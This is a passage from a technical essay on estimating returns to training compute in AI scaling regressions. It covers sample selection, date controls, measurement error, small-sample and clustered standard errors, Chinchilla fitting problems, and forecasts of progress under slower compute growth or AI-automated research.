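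A forecast depends on whether the bend comes from the benchmark or from compute itself. If the flattening disappears on a harder benchmark, the original benchmark's ceiling probably caused it. Flattening that appears on several unsaturated benchmarks, and also within model families, is better evidence of diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues fitted both a simple S-curve and a more flexible curve to closed frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond and got similar results. This is some evidence against a large additional bend on that benchmark, although the curves describe the top-scoring models at each compute level, not the average.

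When scores are near a benchmark's floor, the analyst should drop models by size rather than by score. Whitfill and colleagues dropped Qwen 2.5 0.5B on GPQA this way because the next-larger model, 1.5B, already scored close to the guessing level.

Newer recipes might also raise the slope itself. Ho and colleagues' comparisons of models with nearly equal compute offer a rough check. Yearly capability gains were 1.6 units around 10^23 FLOP, about 0.3 around 10^24, 0.4 to 0.8 between about 10^24.5 and 10^25, and 0.2 to 0.4 just above that. They were 1.2 units around 10^26.6 FLOP, but each of those estimates used only three models. The gains don't rise steadily with scale, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out such a trend.

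### Which models and developers are in the sample

Moving to a frontier sample usually removes small distilled models, fine-tuned versions and models from less experienced developers. The effect on the slope follows the same formula as for release dates:

bias in the slope = effect of belonging to the group × change in the group's share per unit of log compute

Suppose distillation raises a model's natural log-odds by 1.0, and the share of distilled models falls steadily from 60% at 10^22 FLOP to zero at 10^25. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the share by 20 percentage points and the average boost from distillation by 0.2, so the full-sample slope is too shallow by 0.2. A true slope of 0.8 would appear as 0.6, and a frontier sample without distilled models would show a steeper slope.

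Less efficient developers have the opposite effect if they mostly train small models. In Mertens and colleagues' full-sample regression, the ten main developers' models have natural log-odds 0.28 to 1.41 higher than small developers' models at the same compute and period. Suppose the typical difference is 0.7 and small developers' share falls from 90% to zero over the same three orders of magnitude of compute. Without developer constants, the full-sample slope would be too steep by 0.7 × 0.9 / 3 = 0.21 per tenfold increase in compute, which would almost exactly cancel the effect of distillation.

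The MIT data include some small models with remarkably high scores for their compute. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold when small developers are excluded and about 8,000-fold when they are included. In a full sample, these models raise the scores at the low-compute end and flatten the slope. They might have excellent training recipes, but incomplete compute figures for distilled models or tuning to the benchmark could also explain their high scores for their compute.

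It isn't clear whether developers of small models are more efficient in general. Mertens and colleagues found that developers with models ten times larger had efficiency multipliers about 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Counting each fine-tuned version as a separate model can shift the slope in either direction, because the number of versions reflects how popular the base model is. Among the leaderboard models that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the number of versions based on Google's Gemma 2 9B was 27, 65 and then 21 in three consecutive quarters. The slope can therefore change from one quarter to the next when developers switch to a different base model.

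Mixing base models with post-trained ones causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that official base models trained with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones, while the upper limit for post-trained models rose much more consistently. If a full sample includes many small base models while the frontier sample is entirely post-trained, the full-sample slope will include some of the benefit of post-training.

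An analyst can test whether the mix of models affects the slope by keeping one version per base model, marking distilled models, and refitting both samples using only developers that appear in both. Fitting a separate intercept for each developer also helps, but it removes some of the variation in compute, so errors in the compute estimates affect the slope more.

### Why a date control can reverse the comparison

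Recipe gains and measurement error are enough to make the frontier slope steeper than the full-sample slope if we don't control for release date, and shallower if we do. In the next table, the true slope is again 0.168 capability units per natural-log unit of compute. Recipes improve by 0.297 capability units a year, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and release dates have a standard deviation of one year in both samples.

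The samples differ only in how far models of the same date depart from the compute trend. The standard deviation of these departures is 0.87 decades in the full sample (the 2 natural-log units used earlier) and 0.3 decades in the frontier sample. The errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 decades, and did not affect which models were chosen.

| Regression | Full sample | Frontier sample |
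|---|---|---|
| No date control, accurate compute | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| No date control, errors in compute | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Date control, accurate compute | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Date control, errors in compute | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Without a control for date, the slope estimated from frontier models is too steep because training recipes improve as compute grows. Measurement errors in compute lower the slope somewhat, but not enough to remove the excess. Controlling for date removes the effect of recipes, but also most of the true variation in frontier compute. Among frontier models from the same date, the errors have as much variance as true compute, which halves the slope. The full sample keeps much more variation in compute after the control, so its slope falls by only about a tenth.

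A ceiling or a score cut would lower the controlled frontier slope further, so a low controlled slope there is not by itself evidence of diminishing returns.

The two published pairs fit this pattern. The frontier slope was higher in the accuracy regression, which did not include year effects for the frontier sample, and lower in the MIT regression, which controlled for period. But other differences between the samples could have produced the same results.

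In the MIT results, the upper half's slope of 0.467 is 43% of the lower half's 1.096. Suppose the true slope is the same in both halves and the lower half's compute figures are accurate. Random errors in the upper half's figures could then explain the whole gap only if the variance of the errors were about a third larger than the variance in true compute that remains after the controls. That is possible if many of the figures are guesses, but ceilings, diminishing returns and a few unusual models could also account for some of the gap.

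### Telling the causes apart

The order of the checks matters because adding controls can make measurement error worse. At each step, the analyst should record the slope, its standard error and the number of models.

1. **Use the same regression.** Fit both samples with the same outcome, controls and rules for including models. Where the samples differ in several ways, change one rule at a time, starting with the release dates, then the minimum compute, then the number of benchmarks. If the slope jumps at one step, look there first.

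2. **Add the date control.** Compare the change in each slope with the recipe bias predicted from d. If the frontier slope falls by much more than predicted, measurement error is a likely reason. Try finer time controls as well. Mertens and colleagues replaced their three periods with quarterly dummies, and separately with a quadratic monthly trend, and their developer estimates and variance decomposition hardly changed. They ran this check on the full sample, so it doesn't settle the matter for the upper half.

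3. **Replace any score cut with a compute cut.** Check whether the models without compute figures score higher or lower than the others of their date. If most of them are leading closed models, the frontier slope may still be too shallow.

4. **Test the compute figures.** Take well-measured models from the middle of the range and add random errors as large as those at the frontier. If their slope falls to the frontier value, poor data could explain the gap. If it barely moves, look for another cause. Correct known overcounts first, since a simulation with random errors can't reproduce one-sided ones.

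5. **Hold composition fixed.** Keep one version per base model, remove distilled models, and use only developers present in both samples. Then add developer constants. If the gap disappears at the first of these steps, duplicates or distillation probably caused it. If it disappears only with the constants, repeat the error simulation with them included before blaming the mix of developers.

6. **Test for a bend.** Add squared log compute to the full-sample regression, keeping the controls, and see whether the curve predicts the frontier slope. Repeat this on a harder benchmark or a capability score, and within families that have several sizes. Only a bend that survives these changes is good evidence that the return to compute really is different at the frontier.

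## Standard errors and fits to a handful of models

Judging whether two slopes differ requires their standard errors, which are least reliable in frontier samples. These samples are small, a few developers supply most of the models, and one model was often trained with far more compute than the rest. Ordinary, robust and clustered standard errors make different assumptions about how models scatter around the true line.

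### What each standard error assumes

For a regression of performance on log compute alone, let x be a model's log compute, x̄ the average of x over the sample, e the model's residual and n the number of models. Let S be the sum of (x − x̄)² over all models.

The ordinary standard error assumes that models' errors are independent and equally scattered at every level of compute:

SE² = s²/S, where s² = Σe²/(n − 2)

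Robust standard errors still assume independence but let the scatter differ between models:

SE² = Σ w (x − x̄)² e² / S²

The weight w depends on the version. "HC" stands for heteroskedasticity-consistent, and heteroskedasticity is the statistical term for uneven scatter.

| Version | Weight w on each squared residual |
|---|---|
| HC0 | 1 |
| HC1 | n/(n − 2) |
| HC2 | 1/(1 − h) |
| HC3 | 1/(1 − h)² |

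Here h is the model's leverage:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S

Leverage depends only on compute, so a model far from the average has high leverage whatever its score.

Clustered standard errors let errors be related in any way within a group, such as one developer's models, but assume independence between groups:

SE² = c × Σ over groups [Σ within the group (x − x̄) e]² / S²

The formula adds up each developer's terms and squares the total, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. With G groups and k coefficients, the usual correction c is G(n − 1)/((G − 1)(n − k)).

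If the regression has controls, x − x̄ becomes the part of log compute that the controls don't predict, n − 2 becomes n − k, and h comes from the full regression.

None of these formulas changes the estimated slope. If an analyst leaves out release date and gets an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, a better standard error only gives a better interval around 0.75.

### Six models, one of them far away

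The following invented sample has five models within a fourfold range of compute and a sixth with ten times as much compute as the next largest. Compute is in base-10 logs, but the capability score is not.

| Log compute | Score | Leverage | Residual | Slope without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | 1.60 | 0.35 | −0.077 | 0.25 |
| 25.2 | 1.75 | 0.24 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| 25.3 | 1.70 | 0.20 | −0.065 | 0.28 |
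| 25.5 | 1.95 | 0.17 | 0.126 | 0.30 |
| 25.6 | 1.90 | 0.17 | 0.047 | 0.29 |
| 26.6 | 2.10 | 0.88 | −0.047 | 0.56 |

Average log compute is 25.53 and S is 1.593. Multiplying each model's deviation in compute by its deviation in score and adding up the products gives 0.468, so the slope is 0.468/1.593 = 0.29 points per tenfold increase in compute. Dropping any one of the first five models leaves the slope between 0.25 and 0.30, but dropping the last raises it to 0.56.

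Fitting two coefficients to six models leaves 4 degrees of freedom. The squared residuals sum to 0.0307, so s² is 0.0307/4 = 0.0077 and the ordinary standard error of the slope is √(0.0077/1.593) = 0.069. With 4 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the slope.

| Version | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.069 | 0.10 to 0.49 |
| HC0 | 0.042 | 0.18 to 0.41 |
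| HC1 | 0.051 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| HC2 | 0.097 | 0.02 to 0.56 |
| HC3 | 0.27 | −0.45 to 1.03 |

HC0 gives the narrowest interval, although one model largely determines the slope. A line fitted to the first five models predicts a score of 2.49 for the last one, which is 0.39 too high. Including the last model in the regression pulls the line down and leaves that model with a residual of only 0.047. A model's residual equals its miss from the line fitted without it, multiplied by 1 − h, which here is 0.39 × 0.12. HC0 estimates each model's error variance from its squared residual, so its estimate for the last model is small. It also gives that residual the largest weight, because (x − x̄)² is largest for that model. *A Beta-Based Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator* (2026) gives the same explanation for why HC0 tends to understate the variance when a sample contains high-leverage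 points.

HC3 divides the residual by 1 − h, which gives the full miss of 0.39. *From Replications to Revelations* (Kranz, 2024) explains that the HC3 variance equals the sum of the squared changes in the slope when each observation is left out in turn, so the last column of the table is enough to calculate it. The last model accounts for 98% of that sum.

The HC3 interval includes zero, but it may not be the right one. If the relationship is straight and the scatter around it is the same for all six models, the ordinary standard error is valid. In that case, HC3 gives more than six times the true variance on average, and HC0 gives only 29% of it. The data aren't enough to tell whether those assumptions hold. If they do, and the errors are normally distributed, the last model would fall at least this far from the line fitted to the other five about one time in eight. The gap could therefore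 be due to chance, but a bend in the trend would look the same. It is most useful to report both slopes, 0.29 with the last model and 0.56 without it.

None of the five standard errors accounts for a mistake in the last model's compute figure. If that model's true compute were 10^26.1 FLOP, about a third of the recorded amount, the slope would be 0.46 instead of 0.29. Even Epoch AI's "confident" grade allows for errors of about that size.

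A common rule flags any observation with more than three times the average leverage. No model can exceed that threshold here, because the average is 2/6 and three times that is 1, the highest leverage possible. Kranz suggests a measure that works in small samples. Each model's partial leverage is its share of S, and one divided by the sum of the squared shares gives an effective sample size. For these six models it is 1.8. Kranz would subtract one and use 0.8 degrees of freedom. Even with one degree of freedom, the interval would extend 12.7 standard errors either side, so by this standard the data barely constrain the slope.

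Resampling doesn't solve the problem either. A bootstrap repeatedly draws six models from the original six, with replacement, and refits the line each time. About a third of those samples leave out the last model and give slopes scattered around 0.56, while most of the others give slopes nearer 0.29. The distribution of slopes can therefore have two humps, and its standard deviation doesn't describe the spread within either one.

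### Robust errors in practice

Analysts often use robust standard errors as a precaution, but in small samples these errors can make the results look more certain. Kranz tested this on 608 regressions from published economics papers, each with no more than 1,000 observations. For each regression, he kept the explanatory variables, set the true coefficients to zero, and generated 10,000 sets of outcomes with uneven scatter. On average, the robust methods HC1 and HC2 produced more excess false positives than ordinary standard errors. HC1 is the default robust option in the statistics program Stata, and 98% of the robust regressions in his wider survey of code used it.

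HC3 did much better, though it was often too cautious. The methods that did best also adjusted the degrees of freedom, either for effective sample size or with a version of leaving out one observation at a time. With the standard HC methods, false positive rates were extremely high only in cases with a very small effective sample size, like the 1.8 above.

Developer and period constants make the problem worse because each is another coefficient to estimate from the same observations. If leverage is spread evenly, HC0 understates the variance by the ratio of coefficients to observations. With 13 coefficients and 61 models, as in the upper half of the MIT sample, that is 21%. HC1 and HC2 both correct this, but *Variance Estimation for Saturated Fixed-Effect Specifications* (2026) notes that HC1 becomes biased when some observations have much more leverage than others.

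If a developer has its own constant and only one model in the fit, that model has a leverage of exactly 1. The constant fits the model perfectly, so the residual is zero and the HC3 formula divides zero by zero. Some software then returns no standard error, and some returns a number that depends on rounding. The analyst can drop the model and its developer's constant without changing the estimated compute slope.

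The choice of standard error matters less when no single observation dominates the fit. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) regressed the natural log of 18 AI models' prices on the natural log of their training costs. The slope was 0.432, with standard errors of 0.204 (ordinary) and 0.223 (HC3). Switching to HC3 raised the p-value from 0.050 to 0.071, which crosses the conventional threshold but hardly changes the evidence. In the six-model example, by contrast, the HC3 standard error was almost four times the ordinary one.

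For a small sample of AI models, the HC3 standard error is a sensible default alongside the ordinary one. If the two differ greatly, that is a reason to look at the leave-one-out slopes before interpreting either confidence interval.

### Clustering with a dozen developers

Robust standard errors still count every model as independent evidence. Suppose a leaderboard lists ten fine-tuned versions of each of the six models, all with the same compute and score as the original. The slope is still 0.29, but the ordinary standard error falls from 0.069 to 0.018. The HC3 standard error falls further, from 0.27 to 0.014, because each copy of the last model has a tenth of the original's leverage. Clustering by base model raises the standard error to 0.046 with the usual formula and to 0.24 with a version that leaves out one base model at a time.

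The size of the mistake depends on how closely the models in a group resemble each other. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for the simplest case, where every group has M observations:

true variance ÷ ordinary variance = 1 + (M − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the terms (x − x̄)e of two models in the same group. With ten models per developer and a ρ of 0.2, the ratio is 2.8, so the correct standard error is about 1.7 times the ordinary one. Developer constants remove an error that all of a developer's models share equally, but not one that affects only its recent models or only its large ones, so clustering is still useful in a regression that includes them.

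Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, for the same reason that HC0 standard errors are. A developer with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards its own models, which shrinks their residuals. An average over a dozen developers is also a noisy estimate of the variance. Software often allows for this noise by using a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of developers. A 95% interval then extends 2.20 standard errors either side of the estimate for 12 developers, and 2.45 for the seven in the lower half of the MIT sample, instead of 1.96. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that this correction is often not enough.

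They also argue that no number of groups is always safe. In favourable cases 20 can be enough, while in unfavourable ones 200 is too few. In the worst cases, one group dominates the sample. In one simulation with 201 groups, where a single group held half the observations, tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis almost half the time. Very small groups add little information, so a sample with five prolific developers and 15 that released a model or two each is closer to having five groups than 20.

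Leaving out one developer at a time is the simplest remedy, and the results are easy to read. The analyst refits the regression without OpenAI, then without Meta, and so on, and lists the slopes. The same slopes give a clustered version of HC3:

SE² = ((G − 1)/G) × Σ over developers (slope without the developer − full slope)²

MacKinnon and colleagues report that tests based on this standard error are usually more reliable than those based on the default, though sometimes too cautious. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes a Stata package, summclust, that calculates it and each group's leverage. Other small-sample corrections adjust the residuals less strongly for leverage, as HC2 does, and reduce the degrees of freedom when groups are uneven.

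The wild cluster bootstrap takes a different approach, simulating how large the t-statistic would be if a particular slope were true:

1. Fix the compute slope at the value to be tested, such as zero, refit the other coefficients and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each developer, and on tails reverse the sign of all its residuals.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values from step 1 to create new scores. Run the full regression on them and record the t-statistic, which is the gap between the estimated and tested slopes divided by the clustered standard error.
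4. Repeat at least 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of simulated t-statistics that are larger, ignoring sign, than the one from the real data.

The slopes with p-values above 0.05 form a 95% confidence interval. The simulated samples keep each model's compute figure and keep each developer's errors together, so they have the same uneven groups as the real sample.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using this method in almost every case, at least as a check. But the number of possible coin-toss combinations falls quickly with fewer developers, from 4,096 with twelve to 128 with seven. Reversing every sign changes only the sign of the t-statistic, so with seven developers the p-value moves in steps of 1/64. The method can also be far too cautious when only one or two groups contain the variation of interest. The closest case here would be a sample in which a single developer trained all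 the largest models.

The analyst also has to decide how to group the models. Grouping by base model is finer than grouping by developer, and MacKinnon and colleagues suggest choosing whichever level gives the larger standard error. But even developers aren't fully independent, because they build on each other's work. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B shares its base with Meta's models and its teacher with DeepSeek's, so grouping it with either company ignores its link to the other.

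A placebo test can show whether the chosen standard errors are too small. The analyst assigns each developer a random number, adds that number as a variable to a regression without developer constants, and checks whether its coefficient is significant. Over many repetitions, about 5% of these coefficients should be significant at the 5% level. If 20% are, the standard errors are too small for variables that differ mainly between developers, and the compute slope's standard error may also be too small.

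### A high R² from ten points

In a regression of performance on log compute alone, R² and the number of models determine how precise the slope is:

SE/slope = √((1/R² − 1)/(n − 2))

With ten models and an R² of 0.9, the ordinary standard error is 12% of the slope, and the 95% interval extends 27% either side of the estimate. If the estimated scaling exponent is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. Using 100 times the compute would then give a gain of between 5-fold and 19-fold. With an R² of 0.73, the interval would extend about 50% either side.

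Even this assumes that the ten models are independent and fall on a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon regression has 30 points but at most ten models, so the points should be clustered by model before anyone relies much on the partial R² of 0.9.

A high R² also doesn't rule out bias. In the earlier example, where the exponent was inflated from 0.5 to 0.75, every model could lie exactly on the line, giving an R² of 1. Any two quantities that rise steadily together will produce a high R².

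A high R² also doesn't mean the slope is stable. In the six-model example, R² is 0.82 with the last model and 0.85 without it, but the slopes of the two fits differ by nearly a factor of two.

With even fewer points, the usual measures of uncertainty stop working. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes a bootstrap from three points as "essentially degenerate", because three points leave a two-parameter line almost no freedom to vary. For one of its exponents, the paper instead used the variation between fitting ranges as an error bar, and noted that this isn't a statistical standard error. This is reasonable as long as the reader knows which kind of error bar it is.

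### The dispute over 60-fold progress

The December 2025 forum estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 60-fold a year became a public test of leave-one-out checks. Each capability threshold had its own line, and most of the lines were fitted to only five to eight models. The critic who blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B for the high figures said both were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. That would make later models look unusually efficient by comparison.

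The author had already dropped the models on each line one at a time, recalculating which models were the most efficient after each removal. Llama 3.1 405B mattered at only one threshold, and Grok 3 had more influence there. Without Grok 3, the slope at that threshold was still 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. When the author reran the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell only from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year (57-fold to 44-fold), and the median stayed at 1.21 (16-fold).

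The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong. He still thought the fall in the mean was large for two data points, attributed it mostly to Grok 3, and said he preferred the median. He also agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year was too low for this kind of catch-up progress. The author accepted that missing compute figures for closed models could distort the lines. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, and that line would be less steep if o1 used less compute. He also agreed that newer models might be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that the method couldn't support any particular number. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

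The rerun resolves the objection about those two models, but the weighted mean still depends heavily on one threshold. At that threshold, where Grok 3 is the first model on the line, compute fell by 4.5 orders of magnitude a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving it out would lower the mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold, a much bigger change than removing both disputed models.

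The separate lines are even less stable than their average. At one low threshold with only three models, leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 0.06 to 7 orders of magnitude a year. The lines also share models, and GPT-4 is the first model on four of them, so the nine thresholds don't give nine independent estimates. The critic's other complaint, that results this scattered point to an unreliable method, is therefore still fair, and it applies equally to the 2-fold to 400-fold range that Ho and colleagues found with a similar approach. The median is the better summary, but it is much stronger evidence for rapid catch-up than for the figure of 16.

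### Controlled experiments are fragile too

Problems like these also occur in laboratory studies, not just in messy data on released models. The best-known laboratory scaling law had a confidence interval that was far too narrow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in their parametric analysis that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.454, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an interval as narrow as the original would need 50² times as many runs, or about 600,000, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

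This happened because the fitting program stopped early. One of the original study's lead authors later traced the early stop to averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The program also stopped early on every bootstrap sample, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values and appeared to agree almost perfectly.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data and got an interval about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the reported width. Starting every bootstrap fit from the same finished solution, a common shortcut, reproduced the narrow interval. An analyst who bootstraps a nonlinear fit should therefore check that refits from different starting points give the same answer.

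The early stop affected the estimates as well as the interval. The original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which matches how Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla. The exponent relating reducible loss to compute rises from 0.155 to 0.178, so ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 34% instead of 30%.

Another of Hoffmann's methods is biased even when the data has no noise. It involves training models of several sizes at each compute budget, fitting a parabola to loss against log model size, and taking the lowest point as the best size. A line through those best sizes then gives the exponent. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to noise-free simulated losses in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. The fitted lowest point is correct if loss falls equally fast with parameters and data, which makes the true curve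 symmetric, and the tested sizes are centred on the best one. Otherwise it is usually slightly off, because the true curve isn't a parabola.

If that error is the same at every budget, it shifts the whole line without changing the exponent. But researchers have to guess which model sizes to test, and if their guesses drift further from the best size as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too. More runs of the same design would shrink the standard error but would not correct the exponent.

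On data from Meta's Llama 3 experiments, the parabola method's estimate of the optimal number of training tokens was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the full loss formula. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the parabola method for the 405B model would waste 6.5% of its compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Removing badly centred and nearly flat sets of runs made the two methods agree closely.

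Fitting the full formula avoids the parabola's bias but is harder to do well. Czech and colleagues recommend searching only over the two exponents and solving for the other three parameters exactly at each step. In noisy simulations, the worst error in the model-size exponent was 34% with their method, 44% with the standard direct fit and 716% with parabolas. These simulations assume Hoffmann's formula is correct, so they don't test the formula itself.

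Even a careful search can miss the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum on four published sets of runs. On the Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125. Their alternative divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error possible in each box, and discards boxes that can't contain a better fit than the best found so far. It can also calculate the range of predictions from all curves that fit nearly as well as the best one.

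A long extrapolation needs both that range and a standard error. The range reflects the many curves that fit the existing runs almost equally well, while a standard error estimates how much the fitted curve would change with new runs.

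## Matching the estimate to the forecast

A precise slope still gives a bad forecast if it doesn't measure what the forecaster needs to know. For example, forecasts of how much AI progress would slow if training compute grew more slowly differ threefold depending on which slope is used, even when the slopes are all measured on the same capability scale.

### Halving the growth of compute

Suppose frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, while frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 natural-log units. If growth in log compute then halves to 0.75 units a year, compute only slightly more than doubles annually. Yearly capability growth falls by 0.75 times the slope of capability against log compute, provided recipes keep improving at the same pace.

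The slopes below are in capability units per natural-log unit of compute. The last column gives the time needed to gain 1.05 units, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without the slowdown, that gain would take 1.9 years.

| Slope | Where it comes from | New growth per year | Fall in growth | Years to gain 1.05 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Regression with a linear date term | 0.46 | 16% | 2.3 |
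| 0.168 | Llama families | 0.42 | 23% | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | All models pooled | 0.39 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 0.37 | Idealised frontier, no date control | 0.27 | 50% | 3.8 |

The first three rows are competing estimates of the return to compute, though the pooled one is probably too high. The slope of 0.37 is a different quantity, total yearly capability growth divided by yearly growth in log compute (0.55/1.50), so it includes the effect of recipe improvements made while compute was growing.

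If those improvements continue regardless of compute, 50% is wrong. With the Llama figures, recipes add about 0.30 units a year and compute adds 0.25. Halving compute growth should therefore remove only half of the 0.25, but a forecaster who uses 0.37 also removes half of the 0.30.

If research compute drives recipe improvements in proportion, the 50% figure is right. Researchers need compute to test ideas, so halving compute growth would halve both contributions to capability growth. The fixed-recipe slope then doesn't affect the answer, because half of the 0.55 total is the same however it splits between compute and recipes. The truth could also lie between these positions, and if half of the recipe gain depended on compute, capability growth would fall by about 36%.

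Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data, which a developer could perhaps keep improving with little extra compute. But it also suggests that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales, and those gains would shrink if training runs stopped growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of the second case:

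capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. According to the paper, this might not last. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were building large runs, and a long shortage of compute would give them a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

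Even if recipes depend fully on compute, the 50% fall in capability growth would take years. In the slowdown model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, recipe improvement slows gradually when research compute grows more slowly. If doubling research compute makes research 1.4 times as fast, and growth in research and training compute slows together, then with the Llama figures capability growth would be 23% lower at first, 36% lower after a year and 48% lower after five years. The fixed-recipe slope therefore gives the better estimate for the first few months, and the ratio of 0.37 gives the better estimate for the long run.

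Which compute slows down also matters. According to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A rule that limited the size of training runs could leave most research compute untouched, while a chip shortage would affect both final training runs and other research.

| Question | Estimate to use |
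|---|---|
| What would today's recipe gain from ten times the compute? | Slope within families, or with a date control |
| Where will the frontier be next year if current trends continue? | Capability trend over time, with no compute slope |
| What if training runs stop growing but research compute doesn't? | Fixed-recipe slope times the lost growth in log compute |
| What if all compute grows more slowly for a decade? | Total capability growth divided by compute growth, if recipes depend on compute |
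| What could the best post-training achieve at a given compute level? | A high percentile of models with similar compute |

A chip-driven slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their compute faster than the world total, which they can do only until they hold a much larger share of it. After that, their growth would depend more directly on chip production. According to another estimate, cited in the self-improvement paper, world computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If growth in frontier compute slowed from 4.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, capability growth would fall by about 9% with a slope of 0.168 and recipes improving at the same pace, or by 21% if recipe improvement slowed in proportion.

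### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could weaken the link between compute and recipes, because they could increase research labour much faster than hiring can. The most direct current evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR's staff produced after working at Anthropic for eleven weeks.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news summary, gives the figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes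 that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

If that is right, Anthropic's capability growth per unit of training-compute growth roughly doubled within about a year. A ratio like 0.37 can therefore change over time, and one fitted to Anthropic's earlier models would have predicted only about half of its recent progress.

The fixed-recipe slope also affects what this acceleration implies about recipe improvements. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that recipe improvements must have sped up by more than capability did, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, because training compute also contributes to capability and its growth did not speed up. The capability slopes above give similar answers. If capability growth doubled from 0.55 to 1.10 units a year, recipes would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before with a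 slope of 0.12, 2.8 times with 0.168 and 3.5 times with 0.22. Halving compute growth would then reduce capability growth by only 11% at the middle slope, provided recipes kept improving at their new pace.

That condition may not hold, because automated research needs compute as well. The self-improvement paper quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. He uses a model in which

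software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, tripling the pace of software progress takes about seven times the labour if compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if compute grows in proportion.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company had one acceleration, so Anthropic's could be a late gain from the same kind of reinforcement learning rather than a result of AI doing research.

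Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. The public evidence is enough to reject a fixed ratio between capability growth and training-compute growth. It gives much weaker support to the assumption that training recipes would keep improving at the same pace during a general compute shortage.

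### A slope inside a model of self-improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers, uses a compute slope to ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. Its condition is

(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per log unit of efficiency) > 1

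The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and logs are natural. The paper sets the last term to 6.5, the slope from a regression of the index on log compute across models. It sets the return to research to ln 3/ln 3 = 1. This return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With these values, progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more index point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

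The paper estimates the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI, which gives (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but the gain per point is probably rising.

The slope of 6.5 comes from the kind of regression that mixes recipe gains with the return to compute. Simply replacing it with a lower slope would raise the 15% threshold, but a lower slope also implies faster algorithmic progress. The product of the two is the yearly recipe gain in index points, so the threshold is

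growth in research effort ÷ yearly recipe gain

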